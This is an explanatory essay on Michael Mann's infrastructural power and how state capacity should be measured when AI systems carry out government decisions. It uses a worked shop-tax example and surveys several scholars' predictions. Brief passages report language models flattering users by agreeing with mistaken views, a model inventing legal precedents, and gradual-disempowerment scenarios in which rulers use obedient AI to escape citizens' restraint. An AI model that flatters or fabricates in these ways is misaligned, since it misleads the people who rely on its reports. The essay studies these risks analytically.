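# Infrastructural power and the measurement of state capacity when AI carries out government decisions

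## Despotic and infrastructural power: Mann's distinction and the question AI raises

In political sociology, infrastructural power is what a state can get done across its territory, as distinct from what its rulers are free to decide. Mann (1984) introduced the term in *The autonomous power of the state*. Social scientists have since used the idea to compare governments, often under the wider name of state capacity, meaning a state's ability to carry out its policies. They can't observe this ability directly, so they estimate it from things they can count, such as tax revenue or the coverage of the census. Governments now pass some of the work behind those numbers to software, including software that learns from data and software that plans and acts with little supervision. It is an open question whether a government that works this way still has the capacity those numbers are taken to show.

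Suppose a finance ministry decides that every shop in the country owes a yearly charge of 1 per cent of the value of its premises. To collect it from a shop 400 miles from the capital, the state needs several things already in place. Someone must have listed the shop and its owner, and valued the premises in units that both the ministry and the owner accept. The bill has to reach the right address, and the owner, a neighbour or an accountant has to be able to read it. An office or a bank has to take the money and match it to the owner's name. If the owner disputes the valuation, an official must have the file and the authority to review it. If she refuses to pay, there has to be a court, and a bailiff who will make the trip.

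For most of history, states lacked most of this. Mann estimates that in the twelfth century even the strongest European states absorbed less than 2 per cent of national product, and says they had no regular way to tax. Ancient empires claimed far more, but distance limited what they could enforce. Drawing on studies of ancient military supply, he estimates that an army in the Near East before Alexander could march 60 to 75 miles without outside support. Alexander and the Romans may have stretched this to nearly 100 miles, and the limit stayed there until the eighteenth century. Past that range a ruler had to bargain with local allies for supplies, and needed them even more for everyday government once the army had gone home. A tax demand to a town 400 miles away would have gone to some local notable, who presumably collected what he could and sent on no more than he had to. The modern state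 takes the money at source, which on Mann's account no state before about 1850 could do without the consent of the taxpayer or of her neighbours and kin.

### Two kinds of power

An emperor who had trouble taxing a distant town could still have anyone in his palace killed. Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power explains how both can be true. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's rulers may take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Mann uses "civil society" to mean everyone whose power has a base outside the state, and he sorts them into economic, ideological and military groups. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". This definition covers the means of carrying out decisions, such as roads, clerks and files,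 but doesn't specify who makes the decisions or whether they have any right to.

Mann's example is the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her wish (in Lewis Carroll, it is the Queen of Hearts who does this). Her despotic power is total over anyone in the room, but she has difficulty reaching a victim who is out of her sight. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot have people executed at will, but the state they lead assesses incomes, stores and recalls a mass of information about every resident, and can enforce its will almost anywhere in its territory within the day.

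Mann treats the two powers as independent dimensions, and crossing them gives four ideal types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: contemporary capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: the Akkadian, Egyptian, Assyrian, Persian and Roman states | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

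The feudal state governs mostly through infrastructure that magnates, clergy and towns own and provide by contract. A state that rents its AI from a company has something in common with the feudal state. The imperial state has its own agents, but they do not reach far into society without help from other powerful groups. Mann kept the name "bureaucratic", despite its bad associations, because a bureaucracy has great capacity to organise but cannot set its own goals. In a capitalist democracy, groups outside the state control the decisions, and the state's machinery enforces them. In an authoritarian state, no rival group can escape that machinery, and anyone who wants power has to compete for control of the state itself.

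No real state fits its box exactly. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural penetration in exchange for their despotic power, and he points out that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. So the states in the top right of the table may have more infrastructural power than the dictatorships in the bottom right.

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, greatly boosted by industrialisation, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. Non-despotic city-states existed in Mesopotamia as early as the late fourth millennium BC.

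Mann concedes that despotic and infrastructural power, though independent, are connected. The more infrastructural power a state has, the more binding rules it makes, and the more likely it is to have something close to despotic power over individuals and perhaps marginal groups. Capitalist democracies are strong against a single person, even though they are weak against their dominant groups. His example is an official who secretly decides that someone does not qualify for a benefit or citizenship. Negotiation between the state and organised interests does little to help that person.

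### Techniques that nobody owns

Mann attributes the growth of infrastructural power to improvements in logistics, and he lists four kinds of technique that helped. The first is a division of labour among the state's main activities, coordinated from the centre. He sees a small-scale example in battle, where armies that separated infantry, cavalry and artillery normally beat armies that mixed them together. The second is literacy, which allows messages to arrive unchanged and officials to keep written records of who is responsible for what. The third is coinage, weights and measures, which allow people to exchange goods under a guarantee of value that ultimately comes from the state. The fourth is faster transport and communication, through better roads, ships and telegraphs, which move messages, people and supplies. The tax on shops needs all four. A valuer and a collector have separate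 jobs, the demand is written, the charge is a sum of money based on measured floor area, and somebody or something carries the demand to the town.

None of these techniques is unique to the state. Mann considers this important because it counts against the idea that states have a special instrument of their own, and he uses the history of literacy to show it.

Writing began inside the state in Mesopotamia, and probably in the other places where civilisation arose independently. Scribes at city temple storehouses used pictograms to keep better accounts of who possessed what and who owed what to the community. The script was simplified into syllabic cuneiform and stayed within the bureaucracy. The Akkadian Empire and its successors in the third and second millennia BC relied on it for justice and communications, so literacy at this stage supported despotism. The state lost its lead when alphabetic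 script and parchment became common, around the beginning of the first millennium BC. The new pioneers were peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples in loose federations, such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, and their power came to rival that of the empires.

Techniques have also spread from the state to civil society. Statistics, as its name suggests, began as a state activity and later became a tool of large corporations. The Soviet state, for its part, used systems of communication, surveillance and accounting much like those that capitalist enterprises had pioneered in the West. Mann concludes that "virtually no technique" belongs necessarily to either the state or civil society.

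Mann also explains how the outward movement happens. A state needs agents to do its work in distant places, and agrarian states could not keep control of theirs. The agents would "disappear" into civil society with the state's resources, including land the ruler had granted to officers, the profits of office, coin, and literacy, which then became private property. Some societies then collapsed. Others kept using what the despotic state had built but no longer needed so strong a state, until a new use for central coordination started the process again. Mann calls this a dialectic and leaves open whether the industrial state, which controls its provinces far better, has ended it.

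Mann argues that the state differs from other organisations that use the same techniques because it alone organises a bounded territory from a centre. General Motors, he writes, rules the assembly of cars and some of the life-chances of its employees, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. It would have to change its own organisation to do the state's job. States get infrastructural power when a society needs something that only a central organisation of the territory can provide.

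On this account, the adoption of AI by governments from private companies is one more case of a technique spreading. But the literacy example does not carry over easily, because reading and writing spread by copying. When a scribe left the temple for a merchant's house, the temple still had other scribes, who could train new ones. A government that uses an AI system running on a supplier's computers may hold no copy of it. Mann's history is about who else comes to possess a technique, and in 1984 he had little reason to ask what happens when a state uses one it never possessed.

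### Power over society and power through it

Mann (1993), *The sources of social power*, the second volume of his history of power, recasts the distinction as one between power "over" society and power "through" it, as Schroeder explains in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann's work. In the 1984 essay, infrastructural power mostly runs downward from the capital to the town. In the later version, as Schroeder reads it, it also runs upward, because relations between state and society tightened during the nineteenth century and groups in society could press their interests through the same channels by which the state reached them. The state took on more functions and lost coherence as different groups gained influence over different parts of it. Schroeder calls the modern outcome the "bureaucratic–democratic" state.

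The shop tax allows influence in both directions in this sense. The list of valuations that lets the ministry bill the town's shopkeepers also lets them find out that they pay more than shopkeepers elsewhere, organise, and take the matter to their representative. A ministry that could send bills but not receive complaints would have reach without this two-way influence.

In a preface to the 2012 edition, Mann connects "power through people" with collective power, a notion he adopted from the sociologist Talcott Parsons: people who cooperate can do more jointly than any of them could alone. He contrasts it with distributive power, which some people have over others. He also reports a result from the volume's data on the finances and employment of five states (Britain, France, Prussia and later Germany, Austria-Hungary, and the United States). Between 1760 and 1914, these states gained infrastructural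 power over their territories, yet their finances were no larger as a share of the economy at the end than at the beginning, because the economy grew slightly faster than the state. This complicates the use of tax revenue as a proxy (an observable stand-in) for state capacity. The states were also less bureaucratic than people tend to assume. President Harrison, in office from 1889 to 1893, for example, opened the front door of the White House himself on Sundays because the butler had the day off.

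Infrastructural power is not necessarily benign just because the state exercises it through society rather than over it. Slater and Fenner (2011) argue in *State Power and Staying Power* that the strength of the state itself, more than parties or parliaments, keeps authoritarian regimes in place. The mechanisms they list include extracting revenue and registering citizens, which are ordinary operations of any tax office. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) argues that the main wartime danger to democracy in the United States is the use of infrastructural channels for despotic ends, rather than an openly despotic state. The article also treats infrastructural power as reciprocal, since firms and civil society groups can use the channels to contest state actions. Whether infrastructural power strengthens despotic rule or helps society contest the state will depend on who controls the channels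 and who else can use them, which Mann's two dimensions do not settle in advance.

Michel Foucault's related idea of "governmentality" is the way of reasoning by which modern states count, regulate and look after a population. *Comparison of Michel Foucault's "Governmentality" and Michael Mann's "Infrastructural Power"* (Kahveci, 2024) treats the two ideas as complements, with Foucault's describing the state's rationality and Mann's its capacity. In the case of the shop tax, Foucault would ask how the ministry came to think of shops as things to measure and manage, and how that affects shopkeepers' idea of themselves, while Mann would ask whether the tax bill reaches them.

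### Three readings and a product

Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, observed that scholars often applied the concept but seldom defined or measured it with care. Mann (2008) returned to it in *Infrastructural Power Revisited*, published in the same volume of the same journal. Soifer found three different readings in Mann's definitions. Infrastructural power can mean the capabilities of the central state, such as the resources a ministry has for exercising control. It can mean territorial reach, or whether the state's institutions extend to a particular town or valley. It can also mean the state's effects on society, or what people do or believe that they otherwise would not.

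The three readings are distinct, and researchers who choose different ones can reach different verdicts about the same state. Soifer mentions two studies of the Mexican state's project to change society through its schools. One followed the relations between teachers and local communities. The other looked at teachers and the education ministry, and judged the state more successful in some of its aims. Both can be right, since a ministry may have firm control over its teachers even if local communities don't go along with its project.

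He also cautions that resources are evidence of capabilities but are not the same thing. A ministry with a large budget and ten thousand computers may still be unable to work out what a shop is worth, and software makes the difference easy to overlook.

In a note Soifer suggests how the three might combine:

infrastructural power = capabilities × reach × effects on society

He multiplies the factors because he treats each as necessary and none as sufficient. A state that wholly lacks one of them has no infrastructural power, however much it has of the others. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, a hypothetical state with 0.9 for capabilities, 0.8 for reach and 0.7 for effects scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If the ministry then loses its ability to calculate what anyone owes, while its offices stay open in every town and the public remains in the habit of paying, capabilities fall to 0 and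 the product is 0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0. An average of the three scores would fall only from 0.8 to 0.5, which would rate the state as middling even though it could not issue correct bills.

Values of exactly zero are probably rare, because a ministry can nearly always send someone out with a ledger. But small values also reduce the product sharply. With capabilities at 0.1, the product is 0.056, about a ninth of what it was.

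Soifer himself cautions that the formula assumes the three factors can be quantified and have equal causal weight. He also notes that they differ in kind: capabilities and reach must exist before the state can exercise power, whereas researchers see effects only afterwards. If the shopkeeper pays, her payment counts as an effect, but she may have paid out of habit or because her landlord told her to. One could add that a national score for reach hides any places where the state has no reach. Soifer cites the argument that Peru has never effectively controlled its part of the Amazon, and a decent national average would not help a tax collector there. He is also wary of the common assumption that a state that is capable in one activity, such as taxation, is also capable in others, such as policing. He takes this up in a later paper on Latin America, which divides state capacity into security,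 extraction and administration, all of them necessary.

The 2016 version of *State Capacity as Power* objects that Mann never explicitly defines power. The next version (Lindvall and Teorell 2017) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. This is narrower than Mann's idea and in one respect more demanding. Suppose a ministry sends a demand for payment to every shop in the country, and a third of the demands carry the wrong amount. The ministry has reached every shop, but the link between the policy and its intended outcome is weak, even if many people paid. Automation can increase the number of letters without strengthening that link.

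### When software carries out the decision

"AI" covers three kinds of system, which have different consequences for a government. Rule-based automation applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. For the shop tax, it multiplies the value of the premises by 1 per cent, subtracts any exemption and prints the bill, and a clerk with the statute and a calculator can redo the sum. A predictive model learns from past cases to score or classify new ones. It might use the results of earlier inspections to rank shops by the likelihood that their owners have understated the floor area. No official wrote the rule behind the ranking, and there may be no short statement of it, but the ranking is still advice and an inspector decides where to go. An AI agent uses a language model to plan and take several steps. It could read the shopkeeper's letter of complaint, look up the land register,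 conclude that the valuer had counted a shared courtyard, correct the amount and write back. The agent is then exercising discretion, the room an official has to judge whether and how a rule applies to a case. Real programmes mix the three, and a failure in one part can look from outside like a failure in another.

What matters for capacity is the government's position when such a system breaks down, gives wrong results, or disappears because the supplier has withdrawn it. Retained capacity is the working term here for what the government can then still carry out, check and change. It comes with three tests:

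1. Can the government still carry out the decision?
2. Can it check how the system carried it out?
3. Can it change or replace the system?

The term and the tests are this reference's own, but they draw on Mann's concern with whether decisions are carried out and on Soifer's idea that one missing element can cancel the rest.

Whether a ministry can carry out a decision without its AI system depends on people, records and time. If the billing system stops in March and the tax is due in May, the ministry needs staff who know how to value a shop and records they can open without the system. This ability will usually be a matter of degree. A ministry may bill the few hundred largest premises by hand and leave the rest unbilled for a year.

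Checking gets harder as the software does more. With rules, an auditor can recalculate a sample of bills. With a predictive model, the ministry has to compare scores with what inspectors found, and it has findings only for the shops they visited. If inspectors visit only the shops the model flags, nobody finds out about the cheats it missed, so the ministry has to inspect some shops at random as well. An agent may handle each file differently. To check one case, an official needs a reliable record of what the agent read and did, and enough knowledge of valuation to see that the courtyard should have counted after all. A lack of complaints is not much evidence that any of these systems is working correctly, since a shopkeeper may just pay a wrong bill that looks plausible.

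Suppose parliament exempts bakeries. Somebody then has to change the system, and it matters whether that is a civil servant with access to the rules or a company that will quote a price and a date. Replacing the system raises the same problem on a larger scale. Supplier dependence is a government's reliance on an outside company for a system it cannot quickly replace. In Mann's bureaucratic type of state, groups outside the state control it, and the state's infrastructure makes their decisions enforceable. A legislature that cannot get bakeries removed from the billing system has lost a little of that control, even though the statute exempts them.

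A government may be able to check a system without being able to change it, and vice versa. An old rule-based system whose rules the government has published may be easy to check but almost impossible to alter, because the last programmer who understood it has retired. A ministry that buys its AI agents from two competing suppliers could replace either supplier within weeks and still be unable to explain why a particular shop got a particular bill.

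To be fair, the tests must compare what an office can do with the system to what the same office could do before adopting it, because governments depended on others long before computers. The emperor could not check what his notable collected 400 miles away, and he might have needed an army to replace the man. A ministry with paper files and one experienced valuer would fail the first test if that valuer retired. The comparison will therefore not necessarily go against AI.

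Soifer's product, again calculated with invented scores, shows how a ministry could end up weaker after automating. Before automation, the ministry scores 0.5 for capabilities, 0.8 for reach and 0.7 for effects, giving a product of 0.28. A good AI system raises capabilities to 0.9 and the product to 0.504. Over the following years, the ministry lets most of its valuers go because it has no work for them. When the supplier withdraws the system, the remaining staff can manage capabilities of only 0.3, and the product falls to 0.168. If the ministry had kept enough people and records to return to 0.5, the product would have returned to 0.28. Its tax receipts while the system was running would have looked the same in either case.

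## What theory predicts when AI replaces officials

The invented scores for the shop tax were based on the assumption that a good AI system makes a ministry more capable. Most writers would accept this for some tasks, but they disagree about what else changes when AI replaces officials. Some expect only that the state will get better at its work. Others expect power to shift to the people who design the system, the company that owns it, or the ruler. Each change would have different visible effects in a tax office.

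### More bills, fewer bribes

Mann's agrarian rulers lost power through their own agents, who kept land, fees and coin that belonged to the state. The simplest argument for replacing officials with AI is that software doesn't do this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people might lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, and lists what makes AI attractive to a government. AI systems that the government can control take no bribes, build no independent power base and don't resist orders out of personal conviction. They also work around the clock and can put a new regulation into effect almost at once.

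*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) makes a fuller case, but one that depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can match the top tenth of skilled adults in many kinds of mental work. Max Weber identified four pressures on modern administration: tasks arrive faster, officials have to stay objective, decisions have to be predictable, and the law grows more complex. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to cope with all four better than people do. For the shop tax, agents could answer 40,000 disputed valuations in the week they arrive, treat identical shops alike, and read the case law that valuers don't have time to read.

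Better systems may also change whom the state reaches. The US Internal Revenue Service audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, and these audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to an automated system that picks these returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. If they are right, crude automation has extended the state's reach mainly over the poor, and a more capable system could extend it to the rich, whose returns are too complicated for such rules.

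Uniform treatment can also spread errors more widely. A valuer who misapplies the rule on shared courtyards affects only the shops in his own district, but a system that misapplies it gets every shop with a shared courtyard wrong on the same day, and the wrong bills look just like the right ones. Bullock and colleagues worry that many agencies could rely on one underlying model and all make the same harmful decision. On the other hand, an auditor can find a common error in a small sample and a programmer can correct it once, whereas 200 valuers each have their own habits, which may include undervaluing their relatives' shops. The prediction therefore seems most plausible for clear, repetitive decisions in places where officials are often corrupt.

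### A technology that loses information

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think this picture gets both AI and bureaucracy wrong. They treat AI as a "social technology", a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these rely on what they call coarse-graining, which means reducing a complicated reality to a simpler representation that people can act on. Every such reduction discards details, and which details it discards partly determines who gains and who loses.

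They illustrate this with the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it themselves. Grain elevator owners could then mix just enough good grain into poor grain to raise the whole lot to a higher-priced grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. A shopkeeper whose bill depends on an AI model's internal representation of her premises might find it even harder, because even specialists often can't tell what such a representation leaves out.

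Farrell and Shalizi argue that much of a government agency's work consists of choosing between goals that cannot be ranked on a common scale. They are replying to Bullock and colleagues, who imagine that a "single, vast, AGI system" might one day do all of an agency's work. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. More computing power would not have settled how much of one to give up for the other, because the choice was political. Officials at every level make parts of such choices as they work.

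They also object that statistical models, such as today's AI systems, sacrifice performance in rare situations for good average performance, and may give no sign that a situation is rare. They quote Alkhatib and Bernstein, who observe that an official who meets a strange case uses it to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training.

The point about incommensurable goals would hold however capable the system was. The point about rare cases could weaken as models improve, since a better model might handle more of them or at least pass them to a person. Farrell and Shalizi expect the trade-off to persist in any statistical model. How much it would harm a tax office's work is an empirical question that depends on how well the valuers handled rare cases before.

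Farrell and Shalizi expect some gains. Language models could connect paperwork in a field office in Nebraska with national statistics held near Washington, or translate between the jargons of the US armed services. But they also expect people to adapt. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial administrators by economic growth, and some administrators learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials use AI-written assessments instead, administrators can have their staff produce documents written to influence the system. The argument about bribery needs a similar qualification, because the person who enters the floor area might still take bribes even though the software can't. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies that use language models will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts suppose.

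### From the front desk to the design office

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, in effect make policy by how they apply the rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From street-level to system-level bureaucracies*, extended the idea to computerised agencies, where discretion moves to the people who design the system. Bullock and colleagues describe a system-level bureaucracy as one where decisions are centralised, tasks are routine, and few or no front-line officials remain. They say AI may speed up the shift to this type of bureaucracy, even in organisations that have resisted it so far.

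Discretion remains when AI replaces officials, because statutes leave gaps. The shop tax law refers to the value of the premises but doesn't cover shared courtyards. With rule-based automation, a lawyer or programmer fills the gap once for the whole country. With a predictive model, the choices are harder to spot. If the ministry inspects the 5 per cent of shops with the highest risk scores, someone chose that threshold and chose to train the model on past inspections, which reflect where earlier inspectors liked to go. With an AI agent, discretion lies partly with the official who writes its instructions and partly with the company that trained the model. The agent may settle the remaining questions case by case, in ways that nobody chose.

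Legislators have also written some rules on the assumption that officials will often ignore a breach. In 2022, action by the American road-safety regulator led to a recall of Tesla driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as it had learned to do from human drivers. The manoeuvre is illegal, but traffic officers had always been able to overlook it, and software made every instance visible to the regulator. Bullock and colleagues fear that such "perfect enforcement" would make tolerable laws oppressive, but add that it might also push legislators to fix laws that had worked only because officials were lenient.

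Front-line officials can use their discretion to discriminate as well as to help. A valuer who can give a struggling widow another month to pay can also refuse it to a family from the wrong village. A central rule treats both households alike, and a court or newspaper can examine it if the government publishes it. But central mistakes do more damage, as in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments. Bullock and colleagues suggest that centralised control may be the most important of the administrative dangers they review, because very few people would make the decisions. Whether citizens gain from centralisation will depend a good deal on whether anyone outside that small group can see and contest the rules.

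### Staff who can say no

A ruler who wants an unpopular order carried out has fewer people to persuade once a design office has replaced 200 valuers. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state on rulers' dependence on people. They give two reasons why governments serve their populations as well as they do. The more visible one is that people vote and complain. The other is that the state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep their cooperation. They cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens, as a sign of what happens when that need weakens.

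Kulveit and colleagues argue that even totalitarian governments have been restrained in two ways by their need for people to staff the police and army. The government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers or whole units may also refuse particular orders. Both restraints weaken if the government replaces police and soldiers with AI systems that it controls, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they start.

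Replacing officials with AI does not quite increase despotic power on Mann's strict definition, which concerns negotiation between rulers and groups outside the state. Officials are inside it. But an official who refuses to evict her neighbours brings their objection into the state, and a ruler who no longer needs her can avoid negotiating over it. The argument therefore links infrastructural and despotic power, which Mann treated as independent. Rulers become harder to restrain for the same reason that their decisions become easier to carry out, which is that the software does what its controllers want.

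Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises and public services run more efficiently, while citizens lose the means to influence what the state does. A government at that stage would look very capable, and proxies for state capacity might not register citizens' loss of influence or might even rise as it happens.

The prediction assumes that refusals by officials have mattered, that AI systems won't refuse, and that rulers will control them. The record on refusals is mixed. Twentieth-century dictatorships found plenty of people to run their camps, and officials have also obstructed elected governments and minorities, as when a clerk refuses an order to register the children of a disfavoured group. Developers can train AI systems to refuse. Farrell and Shalizi mention Chinese models such as DeepSeek, whose developers trained them to avoid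 direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A developer could presumably train a model not to draw up arrest lists, but then one company, or its regulator, would make decisions about refusal that thousands of officials used to make for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues themselves doubt that rulers would stay in control for long. In their more extreme scenarios, the state acts mainly to preserve itself, and politicians lose influence along with everyone else.

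### Two ways to lose the balance

Bullock and colleagues share the fear of an overly powerful state, but they also fear one that is too weak. They borrow a framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the powers of the state and society are in balance. AI could push a country out of this corridor toward either a despotic Leviathan, a state that suppresses society, or an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

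A state drifts towards despotism when AI makes it easy to watch people. Police used to review camera recordings after someone reported a crime, whereas an AI model could watch every feed continuously. But if the state's subjects get AI too, they become harder to track, and the state drifts towards absence. A shopkeeper's AI agent might divide her premises among a dozen companies, lease the rooms back and forth between them, and appeal against each tax bill. Bullock and colleagues call this contest a "legibility arms race", where legibility is how well the state can see what people own and do. They point out that electronic payments made much more of the economy visible to governments, and that cryptocurrencies then opened new ways to launder money.

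A theory that allows two opposite outcomes could fit almost anything that happens, unless it also specifies what decides between them. Bullock and colleagues give a condition for the second outcome, which is that AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than within government. This is testable, at least in principle. A ministry that automates while shopkeepers still fill in forms by hand should collect more tax. If the shopkeepers' accountants automate first, the ministry should collect less or receive more appeals than it can handle.

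Both could happen at once in the same country. Mann saw a gap between a democracy's strength against individuals and its weakness against dominant groups. AI might widen that gap if a corner shop faces an automated tax collector while a supermarket chain has better software than the ministry.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt the despotic half. Drawing on Yang's work, they note that authoritarian states punish open dissent and so destroy the data a model might use to learn to predict it. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to foresee an uprising, but it matters less to one that wants to tax shops or find a person whose name it already knows.

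### Three Chinese courts

Bullock and colleagues imagine an office after AGI in which teams of AI agents gather evidence and combine their findings into a recommendation, which a human administrator approves or rejects. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that rulers lose power through very similar arrangements while keeping all their formal authority.

Niu separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information and govern in practice. Chinese emperors always had the right to decide, but they couldn't read everything that came in from the provinces, so practical power tended to pass to the intermediaries who handled the documents. A "verification gap" makes this possible, meaning that it takes the ruler less effort to approve what reaches him than to find out whether it is sound. Niu describes three versions of the problem, each from a different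 dynasty and with a supposed counterpart in AI.

In the Qin case, officials were punished for telling the truth. The minister Zhao Gao wanted to revolt but wasn't sure the court would follow him, so he brought the emperor a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and after that all the officials were afraid of him.

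Niu likens the story of the deer to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. If the raters like confident or agreeable answers, the training rewards those qualities even when the answers are false, and Niu cites research in which language models agreed with users' mistaken views. The resemblance is loose, however. The emperor could see that the animal was a deer, and his officials contradicted him because they feared someone else, whereas a flattering model would have agreed with him.

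After the An Lushan Rebellion, Tang emperors used eunuchs of the inner court to send military orders to regional commanders because the civil service was too slow. These Commissioners for Privy Affairs, or *Shumishi*, began as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, a report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if he saw it afterward.

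The counterpart here is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a store of documents before a language model answers. The system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, calculates how close each document is to the question, and passes only the closest few to the model. Suppose an official asks for earlier rulings on shared courtyards, and the system returns five out of sixty. If the one ruling that favours the shopkeeper ranks ninth, the official may never learn of it. The analogy works quite well up to this point, but a ministry can record what the system retrieved and repeat the search by other means, a check that an emperor did not have on his eunuchs. Niu recommends making retrieval decisions observable, which suggests that this difference depends partly on how the system is designed.

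In the Ming case, power lay with those who drafted the emperor's replies. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. One man couldn't deal with all the memorials, so a Grand Secretariat emerged to help. Its secretaries attached a slip to each document with a proposed reply, a practice known as *piaoni*, and the emperor either approved the reply in vermilion ink or wrote another. Approving a draft took much less work than thinking the whole matter through again, so the emperor usually approved it.

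Niu sees the same thing when an official signs a letter that a language model has written, citing Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Checking the brief properly would have meant looking up each case in a legal database. The risk of blame also encourages officials to follow the system, because an official who wrongly overrides it has to answer for ignoring it, while one who wrongly follows it can point to its reliability.

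This is the most persuasive of the three cases because it doesn't require anyone to scheme. The problem isn't new, since ministers have long signed letters that civil servants drafted. But a minister can call in the civil servant and ask why a paragraph is there, and the civil servant's career depends partly on the answer. A model can also produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may be plausible without giving the real reason.

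The analogy has wider weaknesses. Niu concedes that modern governments often submit to AI voluntarily, for efficiency, whereas Zhao Gao and the eunuchs took power that no emperor had meant to give them. Those intermediaries also had their own interests, but when a ranking system shapes a decision, the power the official lost may have gone to nobody, or to the supplier or the unit that configured the system. Each case would need a different remedy. Niu also chose the three courts because each isolates one mechanism, so they don't show how many rulers relied on secretaries and stayed in charge. Niu's additional statistical test, which relates digital administration to publicly recorded AI failures, concerns how visible failures are more than who holds power.

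### Renting from the barons

Zhao Gao and the eunuchs were members of the emperor's court, while a company that supplies AI to a government is outside the state. Its position can be compared to Mann's feudal type, in which kings relied on infrastructure that others owned. This comparison is an inference from his typology, since his own examples are medieval. A ministry that rents its AI also depends on an agreement with an outside owner, and may have to bargain again if the owner raises the price or threatens to stop the service. The ministry's bills reach every shop, so its infrastructural power is high by most measures, but some of that power belongs to the supplier.

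Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a state needs both the ability to govern and the legitimacy to do so. In their view, a state that governs by algorithm while depending on privately controlled computing, data and connectivity has secured neither. The Engelsberg Ideas essay *Infrastructure power* gives the military example of Elon Musk, whose control over critical networks lets him affect how, and sometimes whether, Ukrainian forces strike back at Russian troops.

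Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI may bypass the state altogether, except as a customer. Veitch cites the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, who said in 2021 that its mission was to become the US government's "central operating system". The officer was describing an ambition and had a commercial interest in promoting it, but Veitch believes the company is steadily achieving it. Veitch also considers authoritarian states just as vulnerable as democracies. This is in tension with the prediction that AI frees rulers from their staff, since a dictator who replaces unreliable officers with rented software has to worry about the supplier instead.

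The feudal comparison is imperfect. A baron had land, armed men and a court of his own, and the king could seldom replace him. A software company usually has none of these, and a government can sue it, regulate it or hire its competitor. In other respects, the government may be in a worse position than the king was. A king depended on many barons, each for part of the realm, so if he lost one he still had the others. A ministry may depend on one company for the whole country, and if that company is foreign, the country's courts may have little power over it.

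States have also contracted out work for centuries. Rulers sold private tax farmers the right to collect taxes, and modern governments pay companies to build their roads and run their payrolls. Stokols and Kollar (2025), in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, use the cases of Thailand and Taiwan to argue that a state's infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms. In Thailand, the CP Group's connections with China made it a go-between and helped it obtain state infrastructure contracts. Stokols and Kollar call this networked exercise of authority "extended state infrastructural power". If they are right, dependence on companies is ordinary for states, and AI is not especially feudal in this respect. Mann's concept may need adjusting to account for this. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), an article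 in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, also calls for its re-evaluation.

The reply is a strong one, but contractors differ in what they leave behind. A road remains after its builder goes bankrupt, while a ministry whose AI supplier ends its service may have only its own records and whatever staff it kept. This difference is one of degree, and technology could reduce it. Farrell and Shalizi observe that economic power will be less centralised if small, cheap language models come to do much of the work of large ones. A ministry might then run a model on its own machines. The feudal comparison fits best where a state has no copy of the model, no second supplier and no valuers.

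### What to look for

The table shows what each view predicts for a tax office that adopts AI, and what evidence would count against that view.

| View | What should be observed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises infrastructural power | Staff close more cases, like cases end alike, and bribery falls | Results do not improve, or people learn to feed the system false entries |
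| AI is a social technology that loses information | Common cases go well, unusual ones go worse, and people fight over the categories | Unusual cases go at least as well as they did under officials |
| Discretion moves to designers | Local offices differ less, and one change at the centre alters many decisions | Front-line officials routinely override the system |
| Despotic power rises | Rulers carry out orders that staff used to refuse or delay | Courts, developers or remaining staff still block such orders |
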